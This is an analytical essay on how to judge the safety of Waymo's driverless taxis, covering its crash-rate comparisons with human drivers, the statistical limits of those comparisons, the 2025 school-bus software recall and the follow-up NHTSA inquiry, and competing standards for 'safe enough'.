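Software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of running another million. To claim a higher chance, an assessor needs other evidence, such as a proof, a simple design or experience with similar systems. Learned components provide little such evidence.

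Road vehicles have less demanding targets than flight computers. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, just above the range that Butler and Finelli call ultrareliable (below one failure per 10 million hours). A taxi company also pools the miles driven by thousands of identical cars. In 2015, Google's self-driving project had driven 1.3 million miles, almost always with someone ready to take over. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has now driven more than 200 times as far with nobody at the wheel.

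### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
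|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |

Waymo had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, against a benchmark of 93, and 15 injury crashes at junctions, against a benchmark of 404. Its advantage was smallest in rear-end collisions, at 88 against 169.

The benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and state estimates of the miles people drove. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, which excludes freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading.

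The researchers also have to count crashes the same way for the taxis and for human drivers. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. A taxi company records its own cars' crashes and miles, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile driven. Using the number of crashes instead would make the taxis look about twice as dangerous as they are.

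People don't report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones to NHTSA. Waymo therefore assumes that 32 per cent of human crashes with any injury went unreported, and raises the human benchmark from about 2.6 to 3.77. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage there.

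Some differences between the Waymo and human data remain. Crashes are more common late at night, but the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The human figures also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Waymo can't compare itself with sober, attentive drivers in the same way because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In an insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 per cent fewer than recent models. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the gap.

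### What others have checked

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It reports statistically significant reductions in all three kinds of crash in the table. The reduction for injuries at junctions was 96 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers. Waymo's latest totals use the same method on almost five times the distance, but academic reviewers have not examined them.

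Waymo publishes the data behind its calculations, so outsiders can repeat them. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by two technology publications, Ars Technica and Understanding AI, support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. But Waymo supplies the mileage figures. Quartz, summarising a July 2026 Los Angeles Times article, reports that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Analysts also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that severe crashes are too rare to give large counts.

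The 95 per cent reduction is based on small counts. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, which implies about 58 expected and 3 observed. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction could plausibly be between 85 and 99 per cent. Waymo does not count a crash as serious until it has the police report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the count would double to six, but the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

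The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none.

The combined result is still strong. Even if sober, attentive people had only half as many serious crashes as average drivers, they would have had 29 over this distance, compared with Waymo's 3. The evidence supports Waymo's claim that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on these streets. It doesn't extend to snow, which these cities rarely get, or to freeways, where Waymo has had to correct how its cars handle construction zones. It also doesn't settle the worry about child detection, because the published crash types don't separate children from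 adults.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

Waymo has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. At the national average rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over that distance. This estimate is rough because the national rate includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles.

Waymo doesn't give a separate comparison for deaths and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so up to three of the crashes it has counted could have been fatal. The total for serious crashes looks equally good whether none or all three were. But with no fatal crashes, the record would fall just short of showing a lower death rate than the national average, and with three it would show no difference.

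The fall in serious injuries is still indirect evidence about deaths, since many of the same circumstances cause both. These include drunk driving, speeding and phone use, which Waymo's driverless cars avoid. The inference is weaker for failures that are rare but unusually deadly, such as driving into deep floodwater, a danger that led Waymo to recall its software. A few such crashes would hardly change the injury rate but could account for most deaths.

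Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator, and because the original crashes began with human mistakes, they can't reveal deadly mistakes that only the software would make.

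### Every update changes the driver

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. Combining them is a reasonable way to find out how the service has affected road safety so far, but the combined record is a less reliable guide to the safety of a newly released version.

A strict analyst would restart the count with each release. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace, the zero-event bound gives the time a new version would need to show that it is no worse than human drivers:

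| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death (US average) | 1.09 | 275 million | 2.6 years |
| Crash with serious injury or death (Waymo's benchmark) | 21 | 14 million | 7 weeks |
| Crash with any injury (Waymo's benchmark) | 377 | 0.8 million | 3 days |

The company could therefore check each release against the injury benchmarks fairly quickly, though it would usually have to allow for a few crashes. It could never check deaths this way, because it would replace the software long before the 2.6 years were over.

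Discarding all the earlier miles seems too strict if an update changes only a small part of the software. Salako and Muhammad cite statistical methods for carrying evidence from one version to the next. Some assume that the new version is an improvement. Others let an assessor combine the earlier record with a limited confidence that the software has no faults. A company can also release a system in stages, collecting evidence from a few cars before exposing more people to the risk.

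Salako and Muhammad also warn that records with too little detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an analyst tries to be cautious. For example, a log might count a monitor's errors without separating missed dangers from false alarms. A crash total that combines different software versions similarly lacks detail.

### The school-bus recall

In American states such as Texas, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's taxis had a feature to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA, this feature caused no known failures to stop for school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025.

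That release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a taxi that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified the taxi as blocking the bus. The danger came from combining two functions that were each sensible on their own. The assumption that a new version is at least as safe as the old one was therefore false in a situation involving children.

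Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, its monitoring detected a taxi that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove past the stop arm. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but no collisions.

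The crash comparison does not show this episode. Nobody was hurt, so the injury count did not change, but the miles driven with the faulty software still counted toward Waymo's total. Engineers found the fault because they were also counting stop-arm violations, which happen far more often than crashes. Tracking such early warnings is probably the best way to judge a new release quickly, but it works only if someone thinks to count the relevant events.

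After the update, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the cars were now better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district disagreed. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, all after the update. By then the district had counted 24 violations in the school year.

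It had also issued more than 7,000 citations to vehicles of all kinds, so Waymo accounted for about 0.3 per cent. That share doesn't show whether its cars were better or worse than human drivers, because nobody has published how many stopped buses each group met. A district police officer pointed out that about 98 per cent of people who received a citation didn't receive a second. Comparing Waymo with them is slightly unfair, since a fleet meets far more buses than one person does. But unlike a fine, which changes one driver's behaviour, a successful software correction should change every taxi at once, and Waymo's apparently hadn't stopped the violations.

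In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two taxis. The district recorded two or three more violations afterwards, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Even if the taxis had made 200 correct stops in the test, Waymo could have concluded from the zero-event bound only that their failure rate was below about 1.5 per cent. If the true rate were one in a thousand, there would be only an 18 per cent chance of seeing any failures in 200 stops.

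At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an empty taxi that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The taxi sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The assistant's answer was wrong, but the taxi needed it because the software hadn't resolved the question. Remote assistance is also part of the system that produced the crash record, so a change in staff or training can alter the system even if the software stays the same.

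On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the correction was complete. The agency will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not concluded that the correction failed. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

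Neither side's statement gives a failure rate. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, whereas the period after the correction lasted almost a year. If, for example, there had been 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 50, most would have come after the correction even though the weekly rate had fallen by about 73 per cent. That would still be a poor result for a correction meant to end the behaviour.

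Waymo's record since March is encouraging, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many school buses with cameras its taxis encountered. After 3,000 such encounters without a violation, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 1,000, and after 30,000 it would be one in 10,000. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Three meanings of "safe enough"

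The most familiar standard is that a driverless car should be safer than the average human driver. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) presents the argument that accepting cars once they reach that level may let them improve sooner and save more lives overall than waiting for near-perfect ones. It also presents the opposing argument, that crashes by cars released too early could provoke a backlash and end the industry.

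A stricter standard is that the car must pose no unreasonable risk in any known scenario. This is the approach in ISO 21448, under which engineers address the hazardous scenarios they have identified. A good average safety record therefore does not excuse a known fault that endangers a particular group.

A fleet can easily meet the average standard and still fail this one. In an invented example, a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has 2 serious crashes, while human drivers would have 21 over the same distance. The fleet also encounters 100,000 stopped school buses a year and wrongly drives past 1 in 1,000 of them. During 1 in 100 of those 100 violations, a child steps into the car's path, and the car fails to avoid the child one time in ten. That adds one serious crash every ten years. The fleet still has 90 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, yet its engineers know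 that it illegally passes a school bus about twice a week.

Banning this fleet until its engineers fixed the fault could do more harm than good. If the repair took six months and people drove all the same trips themselves, they would have about nine more serious crashes than the fleet would have had, while the ban would prevent about 0.05 crashes at school buses. A narrower restriction makes more sense. Austin's schools asked Waymo to suspend service only from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, but Waymo refused. This would have protected children at bus stops while leaving the taxis on the road at night, when human drivers are more dangerous.

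A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 raises the same disagreement. A girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near her school, and a Waymo taxi hit her, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a Waymo statement that the taxi braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. If the model is right, the taxi met a higher standard than that of the average driver.

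But the comparison takes the taxi's speed before the emergency as given, and a careful driver might already have been going slower with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the taxi could have stopped completely from about 16 miles per hour in the distance it took to slow from 17 to 6. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are supposed to behave near schools when children are arriving and leaving.

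The remaining standard is a safety case that someone other than its writers has reviewed. Salako and Muhammad explain that UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, gives reviewers a structure for examining the evidence behind such a case. The developer also needs acceptance criteria, the results a version must achieve before release.

Waymo says its crash statistics don't establish that its cars are safe enough. It decides whether a version is safe enough before releasing it, by testing it against acceptance criteria and arguing in a safety case that it poses no unreasonable risk. It then uses the crash statistics to check whether that process worked. This is sensible, but it means the argument for safety depends largely on the company's own criteria and tests rather than on public crash data. An outside reviewer would have to see the criteria and tests to judge whether they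 are strict enough.

Reviewers can strengthen a safety case by looking for counterarguments, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* calls defeaters. The developer must answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Before the August 2025 release, a reviewer might have asked whether the new predictions could make any existing feature act at the wrong time. Waymo's engineers could then have tested this without another 275 million miles of driving, by running the new software on recorded encounters with school buses and checking whether the taxi stayed where it was.
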